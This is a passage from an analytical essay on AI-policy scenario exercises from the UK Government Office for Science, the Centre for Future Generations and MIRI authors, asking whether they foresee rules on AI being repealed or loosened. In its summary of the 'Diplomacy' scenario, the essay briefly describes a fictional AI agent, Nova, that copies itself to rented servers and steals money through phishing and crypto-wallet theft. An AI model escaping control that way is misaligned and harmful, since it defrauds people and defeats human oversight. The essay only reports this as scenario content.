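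The European Union also loosened some AI rules and tightened others in 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and added new bans, as the National Law Review reported in July.

Events since 2025 also don't fit a story of steady deregulation. Some attempts to deregulate failed, such as the moratorium on state laws. The White House accord and the new task force in the autumn of 2026 created no binding safety duty, but they suggest that the government was still interested in AI risks.

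Kokotajlo's 2021 picture of 2026 fits American regulation better overall than either one-way story does. He expected a patchwork of rules and a national government that couldn't act. The match is only partial, because he was thinking of various countries' rules on propaganda, while the actual patchwork consists of American states' rules on discrimination and catastrophic risk. Someone who knew American politics well might also have predicted a deadlocked Congress and active states without thinking about AI.

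### The UK scenarios after their revision

The Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in June 2026, using the same method as before. Comparing the two sets shows whether knowing about a regulatory reversal is enough for scenario writers to include one.

The new introduction describes the American turn from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" and unregulated approach. This turn is part of the background to all five scenarios, but none of the six critical uncertainties is about whether it will last. The six are AI's capabilities, access to models, security, adoption, the displacement of workers and global cooperation. The office divides them into 28 smaller uncertainties, none of which is about how strict any country's rules are. The closest is about human preferences and institutional barriers, and it includes existing laws as a possible barrier to AI replacing workers.

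The office still leaves out British policy, and it still describes the exclusion inconsistently. Its summary of the method excludes intervention by the UK government, but its list of limitations puts "government interventions" in general out of scope. The narratives nevertheless include a lot of government action. In one, the leading American companies have become a public-private partnership and China has nationalised its AI sector. In another, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes countries set shared safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so that narrative seems to include at least one British policy.

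| New scenario | Nearest scenario in the first set | Cooperation in 2030 (out of 5) | What happens to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 3 | Governments make more use of trade controls |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 2 | Western rules have little hold over the leading Chinese systems; possible erosion |
| Augmented Growth | None; it replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Allies agree on safety standards, which some states may be evading; tightening, with possible erosion |
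| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | The US government steers the leading companies; no path for safety rules |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | Safety comes second in an arms race; counted as a fall |

No government in the five narratives repeals, suspends or postpones a rule on AI. Three of the narratives count as showing a fall in regulation under the rule for doubtful wording, but in each case the author doesn't say what happened to the AI rules themselves.

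**Take-Off** is the most interesting of the three because it includes the idea that countries might disregard safety while competing. In the first set, that idea appeared only in a three-sentence wildcard, which a policy team could miss more easily than a main scenario.

The text still doesn't make clear whether anyone withdrew a rule. It describes regulatory constraints on adopting AI as mostly "not an issue" in 2030. That would be true if governments had repealed their rules, stopped enforcing them, or never made any. The high-adoption scenarios rest on a similar assumption, stated in an annex, that regulation hasn't prevented companies from using AI widely.

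In **Open Frontier**, businesses outside the United States and Europe run mainly on Chinese systems by 2030, so Western laws matter less even if parliaments leave them unchanged.

In **Augmented Growth**, policy reverses in the other direction. The United States starts from its growth-first policy of 2026, but by 2030 it shares safety standards with its allies, after dangerous incidents persuade governments to cooperate. The office doesn't describe how American policy changed, although this would be useful to a British official deciding when to offer Washington a deal.

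The same scenario also comes closest to describing a future repeal. In its outlook to 2040, the legal considerations that keep people involved in AI-assisted work "may no longer apply" in a growing range of occupations. This could happen because legislators remove requirements for human review, or without any change in the law if the requirements don't cover new kinds of work.

The revision also lost the only passage in the five main scenarios that counted as a rollback. It appeared in the old AI Disrupts the Workforce and has no counterpart in Transformation Economy. Annex C compares the old and new sets but doesn't mention this loss. It attributes the differences mainly to changed scores, such as adoption rising from 3 to 5 in Transformation Economy and safety falling from 4 to 1 in Take-Off, and doesn't include the change in American policy among the reasons.

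The first set of scenarios had turning points in 2025 but didn't mention the new presidential term. Two of the new scenarios also have this timing problem. In both, AI makes its major advance from 2029 onwards, but neither mentions the presidential term that begins in January 2029.

The office's omission of repeal is easier to defend this time, because the US federal government has fewer rules left to repeal. But British officials may now depend on the safety plans that companies publish under California's law, which a federal law could override. Britain could then lose an American source of information for a second time, and none of the five stories would prepare officials for that loss.

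Departments can fill the gap themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care took three of the scenarios and recast "security" as a question about whether governance frameworks can manage risk without making the country less competitive. A team that has done this only needs to add the question of what happens if another government scraps its framework halfway through.

### Scenarios written after the reversal

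The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in 2025, has more reversals than any of the earlier scenario sets. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, start in mid-2025 and proceed in dated stages. They differ mainly in whether AI soon automates its own development and whether one actor or several control it. Neither factor is about regulation, but the stages include many laws, bans and treaties.

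In the scenario called "Diplomacy", an AI agent named Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly by phishing and by emptying cryptocurrency wallets. The US president calls on American companies to pause new deployments. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models. The two endings then loosen this ban in different ways:

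- In "Licensed utopia", researchers make models much harder to misuse. Both countries partly relax the ban, and companies may run new models in their most secure data centres. A treaty with licences and inspections follows.
- In "Unstable pause", the head of the leading AI company urges a newly inaugurated US president to reconsider. The president permits a limited twelve-month pilot for government-approved research, and China does the same within days.

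"Unstable pause" includes both causes in the test, a new president and competition with China. But its president is newly inaugurated in July 2031, which is strange because regular inaugurations fall in January 2029 and January 2033. The date may be an oversight in a plot that called for a new president.

In "Licensed utopia", a government may loosen a rule because the technology has become safer, a motive that the earlier scenarios hardly touch. Later in that ending, the treaty countries raise the capability level at which their limits apply. The treaty itself provides for an annual review, so this isn't a rollback.

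Regulation also loosens in "Take-off". In 2027 the EU makes the code of practice under its AI Act more lenient for open-source models, as part of an effort to simplify regulation. In 2028 the US administration offers to remove legal obstacles to AI adoption if the leading company releases its best model. "Take-off" doesn't name the obstacles, so the offer counts as a fall in regulation only under the rule for doubtful wording.

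In one ending of another scenario, "Big AI", American companies lobby to weaken EU regulation and hint that they might withdraw from Europe. The European Commission refuses, and the companies begin to suspend their European operations. Failed attempts to roll back regulation are rare in these exercises, but one happened in the United States in July 2025.

A new president doesn't always loosen the rules in these storylines. In one ending of "Plateau", the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models after a wave of cyberattacks, and a newly elected US president promises to be tough on AI-based crime.

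The Centre for Future Generations also produced the only exercise that meets the forum test. In "Diplomacy", the head of the UK AI Security Institute persuades the prime minister to restore the summits' original focus on safety, and Britain and Canada host an AI Security Summit in September 2026. The Centre already knew that the Paris summit had moved on to other subjects, but it still guessed well, since governments did hold a separate safety summit in Barbados that November.

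Four of the ten endings contain a rollback. Two of these share the events of "Take-off" that occur before its endings diverge, so it is fairer to count two of the five scenarios.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take a very different view of where rules are heading. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that focuses on the risk of human extinction from AI. They describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

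- **Light-Touch:** companies develop AI with little interference, much as they do now.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development worldwide, an idea taken partly from Aschenbrenner.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.
- **Off Switch and Halt:** governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.

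Four months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Barnett and Scher treated light regulation as the starting point and called it untenable. Their scenarios have no dates, but a rough diagram shows how one might lead to another. They expect governments to become more involved as AI grows in military and economic importance, and the transitions they emphasise lead away from light regulation, towards either a national project or a halt. This is close to a one-way storyline, although it rests on an argument about what is at stake rather than simply extending a trend.

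Like the worldbuilding contest, their diagram filters out catastrophe. It assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so it wouldn't include a government that abandoned a halt and caused a disaster. Barnett and Scher do take cheating seriously, and one of their research questions is how to monitor known computing power so that nobody uses it to violate a halt. They would let AI development resume once researchers had solved the safety problems. That wouldn't be a rollback, because the halt would end once its conditions were met.

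| Exercise | Date | Kind | Withdrawal | Cause | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | Dated narratives | Met | Met | Met |
| Barnett and Scher | May 2025 | Undated types of government response | Not met in the outlines | Not met in the outlines | Not testable |
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Mostly end states | Not testable | Met, through an arms race | Not met |

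All three groups wrote after the American reversal, but only one included a clear withdrawal of rules, so knowing about a reversal was apparently not enough to make a group include one. The British revision and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios had two advisers in common, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so who took part probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

The dated format is a plausible explanation. Authors who write stage by stage up to 2031 or 2032 must keep deciding whether a ban from 2029 is still in force, a question that authors describing only 2030 can skip. But a comparison of a few works can't settle this. Another possible explanation is that the Centre for Future Generations, as a think tank, can write more freely about an American president than a British government office can.

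Like those in *Intelligence Rising*, its reversals mostly undo fictional rules introduced a few pages earlier. The main exception is the EU's code of practice. No American rule that existed in 2025 is explicitly repealed in any of the ten endings.
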